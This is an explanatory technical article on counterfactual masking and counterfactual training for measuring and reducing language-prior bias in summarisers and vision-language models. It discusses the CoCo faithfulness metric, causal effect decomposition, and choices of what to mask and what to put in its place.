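# Counterfactual masking and counterfactual training for estimating and reducing language-prior bias in text generation

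## What a language prior is and what masking the source can show

Counterfactual masking and counterfactual training are techniques for measuring how much a text generator relies on patterns learned from its training text, and for making it rely more on its source. The source may be a document to summarise, a passage retrieved by a search system or an image to describe. The learned patterns and the source can conflict. To tell their influences apart, researchers hide the source, or the parts of it that matter, run the model again and look at which words stay likely. "Counterfactual" refers to what the model would have written without the source.

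### One word at a time

A language model builds a text word by word. (Strictly it works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but nothing here turns on the difference.) At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the source and whatever it has written so far:

P(next word | source, preceding words)

The vertical bar means "given". A selection rule then picks a word, often the most likely one. The model adds that word to the preceding words and repeats the computation.

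If the phrase "green leaves" is common in the training text, a summariser may well write "green leaves" about a document on red maple leaves, to use an example from *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2021). The word "green" here comes from the model's language prior, which is what it would tend to write given the preceding words and its training, without the relevant content of the source. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) defines the prior more loosely, as a model's reliance on statistical patterns in text, and traces it through the network's internal states, on the ground that comparing inputs with outputs is too coarse. The narrower definition suggests measuring the prior by removing the relevant content from the source and seeing what the model still tends to write.

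Newer models still have this problem. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models that accept both images and text on 4,500 questions about unusual but real scenes, asking each question once without the image and once with it. When shown the image, GPT-5.5 repeated 26% of the wrong answers it had given without it, the lowest rate of the 24 models. The highest was 72%. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to an arithmetic problem. Asked what the boy wrote, most models answer 114, the correct answer to the problem.

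### Dataset bias, and the difference between faithful and true

The language prior is easily confused with dataset bias, which is a regularity of one particular training set that predicts the right output there without being evidence for it. The standard examples come from visual question answering, where a program answers questions about images. Niu, Tang and colleagues report in *Counterfactual VQA* (2020) that, on the first version of the VQA dataset, a program that answers "tennis" to every question about sport is right about 40% of the time. One that answers "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a ..." is right nearly 90% of the time, because people tend to ask about things that are in the picture.

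Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) took this to an extreme in *Mirage*. They trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays, and tested it on held-out questions from the same benchmark. It beat every leading image-reading model in the comparison, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its score came from cues in the benchmark's wording and structure, and would presumably fall sharply on questions written by someone else. The same team found that four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were removed from six benchmarks. Nobody can tell from the score alone how much of that accuracy comes from knowledge of the world and how much from familiarity with the benchmarks.

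A language prior is a property of a model, and it varies between models. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, agreement between models on the no-image answer fell below 80%. Dataset bias is a property of a dataset, and a model trained on that dataset learns the bias as part of its prior, along with patterns that also hold elsewhere, such as bananas mostly being yellow. A method that corrects for one dataset's bias can therefore improve results on that dataset's tests by a large margin without changing the rest of the prior.

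The boy's 110 brings up another distinction. As arithmetic, 114 is true; as a report of the picture, it is false. Faithfulness is the question of whether the source supports what the text says, and a text can be unfaithful and true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, have a case from the news. A BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London never gives the year of the election, yet both the journalist's own one-sentence summary and one model's summary put in "2016". The year is correct. It is also what they term an extrinsic hallucination, one that adds material the document lacks. (An intrinsic hallucination garbles material the document has.)

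Maynez and colleagues would allow true additions of this kind in a summary, which is a defensible position, but the models' additions were seldom true. Annotators found unsupported content in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Those systems are old now, but *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) still treats unfaithful summaries as an open problem for the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Masking helps assess only faithfulness, so it can reveal that "2016" came from training but not whether 2016 was right.

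### Why nobody simply deletes the prior

The prior also helps a model write coherent text. Xie and colleagues credit it with grammar, the use of prepositions and the logical links between sentences. Niu and colleagues separate "bad" bias, which ties bananas to yellow whatever the picture shows, from "good" context. After the words "What color", the prior narrows the candidates to colours, and a model without it would have to rule out "tennis" from the image alone.

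Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with an existing method that penalises answers the model also favours when the image is empty. The rate at which the model stuck to its prior fell from 42.7% to 32.1%, but its score on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images across academic subjects, also fell, from 55.9 to 41.9. They were comparing this method with one of their own, so they may not have tuned it as carefully as possible, but a fourteen-point drop is large. Instead of applying such a blunt penalty, the sensible aim is to measure the prior word by word and correct for it where it does harm.

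### The causal graph and the subtraction

Xie and colleagues draw the situation as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first directly affects the second. Two arrows run into the summary, one from the source document and one from the language prior. (Further up, arrows run into the document itself from the facts it reports and from the prior, since reporters need grammar as well. Once the document is fixed, those arrows play no part in the calculation.)

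*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013, first published in 2001) provides the vocabulary for splitting an influence into parts. For example, a drug may cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The total effect of the drug is the difference in recovery between taking it and not taking it. The natural direct effect is the change in recovery that would occur if patients took the drug but kept to the amount of aspirin they would have taken without it. The total indirect effect is the total effect minus the natural direct effect, which is the part of the change that depends on the change in aspirin use.

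Niu and colleagues applied this to questions about images, with the question in the role of the drug. A question can affect the answer directly, as when a question about the color of bananas prompts "yellow", or through the evidence, meaning a joint reading of the question and image. They subtract the question's natural direct effect, which is the part that bypasses the evidence.

For summaries the derivation is short. Write Y(source, prior) for the output, here the probability of some particular word, and put 0 for an influence that is absent. Then:

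total effect = Y(source, prior) − Y(0, 0)

effect of the prior alone = Y(0, prior) − Y(0, 0)

effect of the source = total effect − effect of the prior alone = Y(source, prior) − Y(0, prior)

The prior's own effect stands where the natural direct effect stood, and the remainder stands where the total indirect effect did. What makes this usable is the term that drops out. Y(0, 0) is the output of a summariser with neither a source nor a prior, and no such thing exists to run. It appears in both of the first two lines, so it cancels. The terms that survive are two ordinary runs of one model on the same preceding words: a full pass, with the whole source, and a masked pass, with some or all of the source hidden, deleted or replaced. The estimated effect of the source on a word is therefore the full pass minus the masked pass:

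P(word | source, preceding words) − P(word | masked source, preceding words)

Take the maple leaves, with invented numbers. Suppose the full pass gives "red" a probability of 0.60 and the masked pass gives it 0.05. The difference is 0.55, so nearly all of the word's probability depends on the document. Had the word been "green", with 0.30 in the full pass and 0.28 in the masked pass, the difference would have been 0.02, and the document would have had almost nothing to do with it. Real cases can look much the same. Xie and colleagues, whose CoCo metric averages such differences over a summary's key words, score a summary that describes the golfer Tiger Woods as "American", which his article does not mention. That word's difference was 0.03, against 0.63 for "Monday", which the article does state. (Woods is American, of course. The low score is a verdict on support.)

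Pearl mentions the ratio as an alternative to the difference, and the two measures diverge for rare words. A surname that rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 when the source appears gains about as much probability as "green" did, but the source has made it 200 times as likely. Ma and colleagues compare log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which captures this kind of change.

### What the subtraction assumes

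We can observe a counterfactual in a network by running it twice, changing only whether the source is masked, and reading off the exact probabilities. This is impossible in medicine, where the same patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes the predictor itself as the causal system in this setting. We therefore know what the model outputs for a given masked input, but not whether that input really represents "no source".

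Masking the source often does not reveal a model's language prior. Xie and colleagues warn that an empty document can make a summariser assign near-zero probability to almost every word of the summary, because it never saw an empty document in training. Those probabilities result from a malfunction and are poor evidence of the model's habits. Niu and colleagues could not give their network an empty input, so they assumed that a part of the model with no input would guess all answers with equal probability. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) treats removing the image as the cleanest probe of the prior, but one of its models, Molmo-7B-D, returns nothing without an image, so a plain grey image has to be used instead.

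Even when the model responds, the wording of the prompt matters. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions without their images. Its accuracy on all three benchmarks was lower when the prompt acknowledged that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt did not mention the missing image. The apparent prior changed with the wording, which violates the condition that causal inference calls consistency. Feder and colleagues explain this as the requirement that each level of a treatment have a single outcome. Any estimate of the prior is therefore specific to how the prompt presents the missing source.

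Source information also leaks, less obviously, through the preceding words, which both passes share. If the summary so far contains "maple" and "autumn", the masked pass has a good clue to "red", and the subtraction counts that clue as part of the prior even though it came from the document.

The difference between the passes with and without the source masked also includes interaction, meaning effects that the source and prior produce only in combination. Xie and colleagues considered measuring the source's effect with the prior switched off, but rejected the idea because nobody can block the prior of a working summariser. The prior is therefore on in both passes. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a textbook example of interaction in which a drug activates a protein and then needs that protein to attack the disease. Neither works without the other, so the direct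 and indirect effects are both zero while the total effect is not.

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, give the algebra for the case where everything is yes or no. They split a total effect into four parts, two of which pass through the mediator (the aspirin, in the earlier example): a pure indirect effect, and a mediated interaction. Subtracting the natural direct effect leaves both of these in the remainder. The same bookkeeping works for summaries:

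Y(source, prior) − Y(0, prior) = [Y(source, 0) − Y(0, 0)] + interaction

where the interaction is Y(source, prior) − Y(0, prior) − Y(source, 0) + Y(0, 0). The bracket is the effect that the source would have on a model with no prior. On the strictest reading of "no prior", such a model could not make sense of a document at all, so the bracket is presumably close to zero and nearly the whole estimate is interaction.

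One of the summaries that Maynez and colleagues examined begins "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The article mentions UKIP, a British political party, only because Goldsmith hoped to win over some of its supporters. The model took the party's name from the article and presumably learned from news training data to introduce politicians by party. With the article hidden, "UKIP" would be a very unlikely opening word, so the subtraction would attribute it to the source. That would be correct about the cause, but the summary would still be wrong. The method should do better on "Nigel". The party's best-known leader was Nigel Farage, so the name probably stays likely after "UKIP leader" with or without the article. A large difference shows that a word depends on the source, but not that the source supports it. Xie and colleagues claim only that dependence makes consistency more likely.

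### Two meanings of counterfactual training

Counterfactual masking means estimating the prior from a masked pass. Counterfactual training has two meanings. In *Counterfactual Debiasing for Generating Factually Consistent Text Summaries* (Dong, Xie and colleagues, 2023), it means training a separate component to represent the prior. The paper's system, CoFactSum, also uses masking. Its second decoder (the part of a network that produces the words) learns to predict summaries from the unimportant parts of the document, and the system subtracts this decoder's output much as it would subtract a masked pass.

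Other researchers use "counterfactual training" to mean training the generator itself on masked or altered sources so that it relies less on the prior. Feder and colleagues describe the general method, which is to construct altered examples, add them to the training data, and penalise the model if its output changes when the alteration should not matter. The generator should rely on the prior only as much as it needs to write well, which is nearly the opposite of the goal for the separate component, which should rely on the prior as much as possible.

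Researchers estimate the language prior by choosing what to hide and what to put in its place, or by training a component to imitate the prior. They subtract the estimate either to score a finished text or to change the model's word choices as it writes. They can also train the generator to rely less on the prior. They then have to check that the text has become more faithful, because a score can rise simply because a test set happens to reward answers that go against the prior, or because the model says less.

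## Scoring a summary by masking its source

CoCo, short for Counterfactual Consistency, uses the subtraction to measure how closely a finished summary keeps to its source document, whether a model or a person wrote the summary. Xie and colleagues chose which words to look at, what to hide, and which model supplies the probabilities. Some rival methods use one program to write questions about the summary and another to answer them from the summary and again from the document, then lower the score when the answers don't match. CoCo needs only one summarisation model, run twice.

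### The procedure

1. Select the key words of the summary, mainly its nouns and verbs. A part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, finds them.
2. Mask the content of the source that relates to those key words. All the key words share one masked source, whereas the later system by Dong and colleagues changes its mask at each word.
3. Give the full source to a summarisation model, the scorer, and step through the summary. At each position the scorer receives the summary so far and computes probabilities for the next word. Record the probability of the word that the summary actually has there. Then do the same with the masked source.
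4. For each key word, subtract the masked-pass probability from the full-pass probability, and average the differences.

For a summary with n key words, the formula is:

CoCo = (1/n) × Σ [P(word | source, preceding words) − P(word | masked source, preceding words)]

where the sum Σ runs over the key words only.

CoCo can hide different amounts of the source in step 2. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, the summary reports that researchers have found a gene that seems to curb coffee consumption, and the source is a news story about a DNA variation "in a gene called PDSS2". To mask "gene", CoCo can hide only that word, the five-word span centred on it, each sentence that mentions the gene, or the whole story.

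Xie and colleagues leave function words such as "the" and "of" out of the CoCo score because their probabilities are usually far higher than those of key words and would dominate it. But most of that high probability cancels in a difference between two passes, so the real problem is probably dilution. If a summary had as many function words as key words, the function words' near-zero terms would roughly halve its average. The function words still stay in the summary as context. The key words can also suit the task, and Xie and colleagues suggest disease names for radiology reports.

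The scorer should be a different model from the one that wrote the summary. A summariser chooses words to which it gives high probabilities, so it also gives high probabilities to its mistakes. *HaRiM+* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2022) shows how large this bias can get. Its metric, which is closely related to CoCo, starts from the log-probabilities of the full pass and adds a penalty that grows when a word is about as likely with an empty source. Among several summaries of an article about Manchester City losing to Crystal Palace, the human-written one scored 1.72, and one by a model identical to the scorer scored 3.70. That model's summary says Yaya Touré was left on the bench, although the article reports that he got City back into the game with 12 minutes left.

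### Tiger Woods at Augusta

Xie and colleagues' worked example starts from an article in which Tiger Woods declares himself ready to compete for a fifth Masters title, after 11 holes of practice at Augusta National on Monday. The summary reads: "The American completed 11 holes of practice at Augusta on Monday." They give the differences for three of its words:

| Word | Full pass minus masked pass |
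|---|---|
| American | 0.0251 |
| Augusta | 0.4115 |
| Monday | 0.6346 |

The mean of the three is 0.357. Without "American" it would be 0.523, so one true but unsupported word lowers the mean considerably. A full CoCo score would also include words such as "completed" and "practice".

Xie and colleagues attribute "American" to the language prior, but a difference of 0.0251 would point to the prior only if the word was likely in both passes. It seems more plausible that the word was unlikely in both. "American" is the second word of the summary, so only "The" came before it, and if the mask hid the sentence with Woods's name, the masked source contained no golfer for the word to describe. A low score means that the source did little to raise a word's probability, so attributing the word to the prior also requires knowing its probability in the masked pass.

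### Agreement with human raters

Xie and colleagues tested CoCo on three sets of machine-written news summaries that people had rated for consistency with the source. QAGS-CNN/DM has 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. QAGS-XSUM has 239 single-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The third set is 1,200 summaries from SummEval, covering 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles, with three expert ratings per summary. They measured agreement between scores and ratings by Pearson correlation, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 100 means a perfect positive one.

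| What the mask hides | QAGS-CNN/DM | QAGS-XSUM | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key words alone | 55.79 | 19.02 | 42.67 |
| Five-word spans | 57.28 | 18.71 | 43.57 |
| Sentences | 58.84 | 24.08 | 42.04 |
| Whole document | 55.27 | 19.57 | 41.18 |
| Best rival metric | 49.18 | 20.04 | 38.02 |

On QAGS-CNN/DM, every version of CoCo beat the best competing metric, QuestEval, which is a question-and-answer method. ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, had a correlation of only 29.01. On QAGS-XSUM, only sentence masking beat the best competing metric, and its correlation of 24.08 means it accounts for about 6% of the variation in the human ratings, compared with 35% on QAGS-CNN/DM.

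Xie and colleagues attribute the pattern to masks that are too small or too large. If a mask hides only a word, the scorer can often guess it from the surrounding text, so the masked pass still contains information from the source. If it hides the whole document, the scorer may give near-zero probabilities to everything, as they warn can happen with empty documents. The masked pass then no longer represents the prior, and the difference between the two passes is little more than the full pass alone.

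The explanation is sensible, but the numbers lend it only modest support. Span masking was the best choice on SummEval and the worst on QAGS-XSUM. With 239 summaries, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 24 runs from about 12 to 36, which easily takes in the other three results. (All four versions scored the same summaries, so a paired test would be sharper.)

The low figure on QAGS-XSUM may come partly from the scorer. For that dataset Xie and colleagues used BART, a standard summarisation model, trained on XSum, the BBC collection. The summaries under test also came from BART, so the scorer was close to the model it was scoring, which a separate scorer is supposed to avoid. Replacing it did not help, however, as three other scorers produced figures between 17.88 and 21.66. The training data may also contribute. XSum's human-written summaries often add facts that the article lacks,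 like the "2016" in the Goldsmith summary, so a scorer trained on them learns to give unsupported words higher probability. Son and colleagues chose not to use an XSum-trained scorer for a similar reason, even though it might have raised their correlations.

### How much the subtraction adds

CoCo soon lost its lead on two of three datasets. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Masked Summarization to Generate Factually Inconsistent Summaries for Improved Factual Consistency Checking*, reran it and compared it with classifiers trained to recognise inconsistent summaries. To make training examples for their own classifier, they hid names and noun phrases in articles and in human-written summaries, and had a model fill the gaps in the summaries with plausible guesses, most of them wrong. This classifier scored 37 on QAGS-XSUM and 52 on SummEval, compared with CoCo's 20 and 42. CoCo still ranked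 first on QAGS-CNN/DM, where it scored 67, higher than its original figure, and the classifier scored 62.

BARTScore has no masked pass and scores a summary by the average log-probability of its words in the full pass. It still beats CoCo on QAGS-CNN/DM, by 71.43 to 58.84, in the results reported in *CoP* (She, Geng and colleagues, 2022). On QAGS-XSUM, CoCo is slightly ahead, by 24.08 to 22.65. She and colleagues still favour a subtraction, but they object to CoCo's version because a document full of gaps is itself unnatural text. Their own method adds the summary to the input instead of hiding anything, and it beat BARTScore by about four points on QAGS-XSUM.

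BARTScore lacks CoCo's subtraction, but it also differs in using logarithms and counting every word. Son and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they ran BARTScore and their own metric on the same BART model, so the two differ only in the penalty for the prior. They measured agreement with human raters using Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how often two rankings put a pair of summaries in the same order. The penalty raised the correlation from 47.0 to 47.8 on QAGS-CNN/DM and from 7.2 to 7.6 on QAGS-XSUM, so the full pass alone accounted for most of the agreement.

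They also report a baseline that needs no language model. It counts the four-word sequences in the summary that do not occur in the article, and fewer such sequences give a better score. Its Pearson correlation is 60.0 on QAGS-CNN/DM, slightly above CoCo's published figure, but only 10.7 on QAGS-XSUM. Summarisers for CNN and Daily Mail articles copy a lot, and a copied passage is usually faithful, so a metric can do well on that dataset by detecting copying. CoCo is well suited to this because a copied word's probability drops when the sentence it was copied from is hidden. It is unclear how much of CoCo's success on QAGS-CNN/DM comes from detecting copying, but this would explain why CoCo does so much worse on QAGS-XSUM, where the BBC summaries reword their sources.

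### From dependence to faithfulness

CoCo is based on the assumption that a summary which depends more on its source is more likely to be faithful to it. However, an unfaithful summary can still depend heavily on its source, and a faithful one can depend on it only weakly.

Suppose an article is about Barack Obama and the summary names him. After "Barack", the scorer might give "Obama" a probability of 0.95 with the article and 0.90 with the article masked. The difference is 0.05, barely more than "American" got, even though the article fully supports the name. A word with a probability of 0.90 in the masked pass can gain at most 0.10, however clearly the source states it. A faithful summary of a predictable story can therefore score lower than a faithful summary of an unusual one, so comparing CoCo scores across documents is risky.

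In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often this kind of overlap misleads. They had language models answer questions from five retrieved passages, then replaced a date or other number in the passages with a false one and asked again. A model that reported the false value must have taken it from the passages, and one that repeated the original value had relied on memory. One mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-7B, made 220 claims whose value it could also produce without the passages. For such claims the two passes will often agree, which looks like reliance on the prior, but in 191 of the 220 the model reported the false value when the passage was altered.

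Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods for separating memory from source, and the best was the contrast between runs with and without the passages, taken at the disputed word. Averaged over six models, it ranked a claim from memory above a claim from the passages about 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they took the contrast over the whole sentence, the figure fell to 70% or less, which is some evidence for CoCo's restriction to key words. They still object that the contrast measures what a model already knew, which is a poor guide to what it used.

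The opposite failure is a word that depends on the source but misreports it. In an example from Lee and colleagues, an attack killed 147 people and injured 104, 19 of them critically, but the summary puts 147 people in critical condition. Both the number and the condition come from the article, and a scorer would have little reason to predict either with the article masked. Whether CoCo catches the error therefore depends on the full pass. A scorer that handles the article well will give "critical" a low probability straight after "147 people are in", so the difference between the passes will be small, as it should be for an error. A scorer prone to the same confusion as the summary will give the word a high probability, and the masked pass won't correct for this because the language prior did not cause the mistake.

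Son and colleagues tested two deliberate errors of this kind on the Manchester City article. The human-written summary says that Eliaquim Mangala, a £40m signing, was left on the bench. When they replaced his name with that of Wilfried Zaha, who played for the other side, the score fell from 1.72 to 1.56. When they wrote that Mangala was *not* left on the bench, it fell to 1.53. Both changes are in the right direction, but they are tiny compared with the two points that the scorer's counterpart gained for a summary with an error of its own. These results come from one article and a metric related to CoCo, so CoCo itself might do somewhat better.

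Averaging makes single errors even harder to see. If ten key words each have a difference of 0.50 and one of them falls to 0.03, the score drops only from 0.50 to 0.453. The word-by-word list of differences is more useful than the average for finding mistakes.

### Long-form answers

Mahapatra, Blagojevic and colleagues (2021), in *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks*, carried CoCo over to long-form question answering, in which a system retrieves passages about a question and writes a paragraph in reply. The passages, joined together, take the place of the source document, and the rest of the procedure stays as it was. They also proposed a measure of grounding:

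grounding = CoCo with the retrieved passages − CoCo with random passages

If an answer draws on the retrieved passages, they should score clearly better than random ones. Mahapatra and colleagues report this comparison for one question, about why water at room temperature feels colder than the air around it. The random passages scored better by 0.147, and they conclude that the answer came from the language model itself and had little to do with the retrieved passages.

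That conclusion may well be right. Their system wrote the same answers whatever it retrieved, and the dataset, ELI5, is notorious for test questions that are paraphrased in the training data. But the gap of 0.147 is odd support for the conclusion. If the answer came entirely from the prior, masking either set of passages should change almost nothing, and both scores should be close to zero. The gap means that either masking irrelevant text lowered the probability of the answer's key words or masking relevant text raised it. Both look more like side effects of masking than evidence about grounding. Mahapatra and colleagues themselves ask for many more experiments before anyone relies on the metric.

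### CoCo beside current evaluators

Researchers now rarely include CoCo in their comparisons. It is not among the six evaluators in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) or the ten methods that Abbas and colleagues compared, so we can only infer how it compares with current tools.

Those tools mostly check support directly. Some are entailment models, which estimate whether one text follows from another. MiniCheck, a small model trained on synthetic errors, matches GPT-4's accuracy on a standard benchmark at about a four-hundredth of the cost, according to *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026). Others are general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared such judges with a human annotator on 492 summary sentences. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10–14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and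 the weakest judge disagreed on up to 29%. Because these checkers look for contradictions with the source, they can in principle catch the 147 people in critical condition, and they should not mark down "Obama" for being predictable.

Automatic evaluators also have weaknesses, some of which CoCo probably shares. Ramprasad and Wallace sorted summaries by whether a simple classifier could grade them correctly from surface features such as word overlap. All six evaluators they tested did worse on the summaries that the classifier got wrong. Most also gave an inconsistent summary a much better score after a random sentence from the source was added to it. CoCo would very likely do the same, because masking the source makes the copied words much less probable, which raises the average difference that CoCo uses as its score. For short hotel descriptions, *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found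 that plain word overlap beat most trained metrics, much as counting copied sequences worked well on QAGS-CNN/DM.

GPT-4o-mini, the judge in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests, was the hardest to fool with such edits, but its own language prior affected its verdicts. They gave it Wikipedia articles with altered facts, each with one summary that matched the altered article and one that was true but unsupported. It rated the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the articles were accurate and the unsupported summaries were false. This is the same problem as in the "American" example, but in the evaluator. CoCo should be less prone to it because it subtracts an estimate of the scorer's prior, but Ramprasad and Wallace did not test that.

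Detectors for systems that answer from retrieved passages also use the idea behind CoCo. *InterpDetect* (2025) starts from the same assumption, that a grounded answer relies more on the passages than on stored knowledge, and trains a classifier on signals from inside a small separate model. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) stays closer to CoCo's two passes by running the model once with the retrieved documents and once with random ones, then measuring the difference between the two sets of next-word probabilities. It also estimates the use of internal knowledge from how late in the network's layers the final prediction takes shape. A small difference in probabilities and a high estimate of internal knowledge use count as signs of an unsupported answer. On one benchmark, HalluRAG, this method ranked unsupported answers above supported ones more than 90% of the time.

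Yeh and colleagues also checked whether their scores track use of the source, a step they find missing from earlier work of this kind. The first measurement was higher with retrieved documents than without them, and higher for summarising than for answering questions, as it should be. But these are differences between averages over more than 65,000 tokens, so the measurement could still be wrong about many individual words. A word like "Obama", which the source supports but the model would have written anyway, still gets a low value for use of the source.

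## Choosing what to remove and what to put in its place

CoCo and LUMINA compare a run with the source to a run without it, so their results depend on what the model receives in the second run. The choice of how much of the source to remove and the choice of what to put in its place can each change the estimate of the language prior a great deal.

### How much to take away

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) uses a passage that begins "The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917". Suppose a model summarising this passage has written "The United States declared war on". How much of the probability it gives to "Germany" as the next word comes from the passage?

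Hiding the whole passage shows what the model would write after those words without any information about the document. The probability would presumably spread over several countries, such as Japan, Germany and Spain. The estimated effect of the source then includes everything the passage contributed, including its topic and period. This effect is large, but it doesn't show which part of the passage mattered.

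If the researcher hides only the relevant part, here the sentence about the declaration, the model still sees the rest of an article about the First World War. The masked pass then represents the prior for a text on that topic. This is useful when the model may be writing what such articles usually contain instead of what this one reports. However, the researcher has to find every relevant sentence, because a later paragraph that mentions German submarines would still reveal the answer.

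A masked source can still contain evidence for the fact it is supposed to hide, a problem called leakage. For example, masking only the name "Germany" leaves the date. The United States declared war on only one country in April 1917, so a model that has learned some history will give "Germany" a high probability in the masked pass. The subtraction will then attribute the word to the prior, even though the prediction depended on the date in the passage.

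How much of the document to hide depends on the purpose. Hiding all of it tests whether the model would have written the word without the document, while hiding one fact tests whether it would have written the word if the document had left that fact out. The second test is closer to what happened when summarisers added "2016" to the story about Zac Goldsmith.

Researchers who edit texts to change a classifier's decision face a similar trade-off. According to *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), masking too many words produces a text that no longer resembles the original, while masking too few may leave the decision unchanged. Most methods use a fixed rule, such as masking the highest-scoring words. CoCo's best results likewise came from masks of intermediate size.

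### Too little and too much in one experiment

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier labelled 76.68% of the test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%.

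A new classifier trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53% accuracy, so the remaining tenth of the pixels held enough information to classify most of the photographs correctly. The first classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on photographs with missing pixels.

These results show both ways a masked input can go wrong. The 63.53% shows leakage, since neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other and the remaining ones still reveal the answer. Documents are redundant too, because names recur and dates imply events. The 0.5% shows the effect of an input unlike anything in training, where the output reflects the unfamiliarity of the input as well as whatever the model would normally guess. The first classifier's answers on speckled photographs therefore can't be treated as its guesses without a picture, because most of the picture was still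 there and the answers were not its usual guesses.

Hooker and colleagues built on this result with ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test that compares methods for ranking pixels by importance. The tester removes the pixels that a method ranks highest from both the training and the test images, trains a new classifier and measures how far accuracy falls. Hooker and colleagues argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it as uninformative, and that retraining makes this possible.

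The retrained classifier is a different model from the one under study, as they acknowledge. This may be tolerable for ranking pixels, because the images contain the same information for both models. But a language prior belongs to a particular set of weights, so retraining changes what the researcher set out to measure. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, also found that processing an importance map afterwards often improves its ROAR score, even though this cannot add information about the model. They attribute this artefact to the test's bias towards blurry masks.

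Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that replacing words does cause the change in a single trained model's output, but that the output for an unfamiliar input can depend largely on the model's starting weights and training settings. Suppose someone trains BERT, a language model that reads text to classify it, to label single words as positive or negative, then explains a label by replacing the word with a mask symbol. Every masked input is then the same lone symbol, which never appeared in the sentiment training. Training with another random seed might change the output for that symbol, and with it the apparent importance of every word. An estimate of the language prior made this way would have the same defect and should not be read as a habit learned from text.

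### What to put in the gap

The usual replacements differ in what the masked pass then represents.

| Replacement | What the masked pass represents | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: delete the text or send no image | The output for a shorter or absent source | The remaining text joins up into something odd, or the model refuses to answer |
| A mask symbol | A guess about a source with something hidden | The symbol means nothing to a model that never trained with it |
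| Another example's source | The prior plus evidence about something else | The output follows the wrong source, or the wrong source happens to fit |
| A blank or noisy image | The output for a picture with little or no content | The model describes the blank, or faint content survives the noise |
| A realistic edit | The output for a similar source with a different fact | The new fact counts as evidence, or a clumsy edit confuses the model |
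| Blocked attention | The output when the model cannot draw on chosen parts of the source | Information has already spread to the parts that remain |

Attention lets a network use other parts of its input as it processes each part. Blocking attention to chosen parts of the text or image sets their weight to zero but leaves them in the input. If the block applies only while the model writes its answer, earlier layers may already have mixed the blocked content into neighbouring parts.

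Hase and colleagues compared five of these options on classifiers that judge the sentiment of film reviews or whether one sentence follows from another. They removed the same randomly chosen 20%, 50% or 80% of the words for each option, so any differences in accuracy came from the replacement. Blocking attention and using the mask symbol did best, and the better of the two beat the third-best option by 1.6 to 5.5 points. Deleting the words was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention, and replacing them with a row of zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than using the mask symbol.

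Realistic text from a language model did worst. Its accuracy was regularly more than ten points below that of the best option, even though Hase and colleagues averaged the classifier's predictions over many fillings. This result should not count too heavily against realistic text, because they use accuracy as a stand-in for how familiar an input is, and a filling can also add new evidence about the label. If "dull" replaces "fantastic", a classifier that switches to "negative" is working properly.

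The mask symbol did well partly because the models tested, BERT and its successor RoBERTa, learned language by filling in masked words and so had seen the symbol constantly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a text generator that also trains by predicting masked words, and argues that the symbol comes to represent "no information at this position". Ordinary generators, which predict each word from the preceding ones, have no such symbol and never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information.

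By contrast, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a mask symbol for large language models, for example in place of "green" in "He is a green hand", as a baseline without unfamiliar artefacts. That seems right for models trained with the symbol. Other models have not been trained with it, so for them it is an odd string in the middle of a sentence, and the sceptical view is safer. The paper also lists weaknesses of the usual replacements for images. Average or zero values add artificial grey or black dots, and blurring removes fine detail but leaves coarse shapes.

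Hase and colleagues' remedy is counterfactual training, which here means training the model itself on masked inputs. They add a second copy of each training batch, with 50–95% of the words removed and the original labels kept. This lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets, and raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points. The differences between replacements for the removed words almost disappeared.

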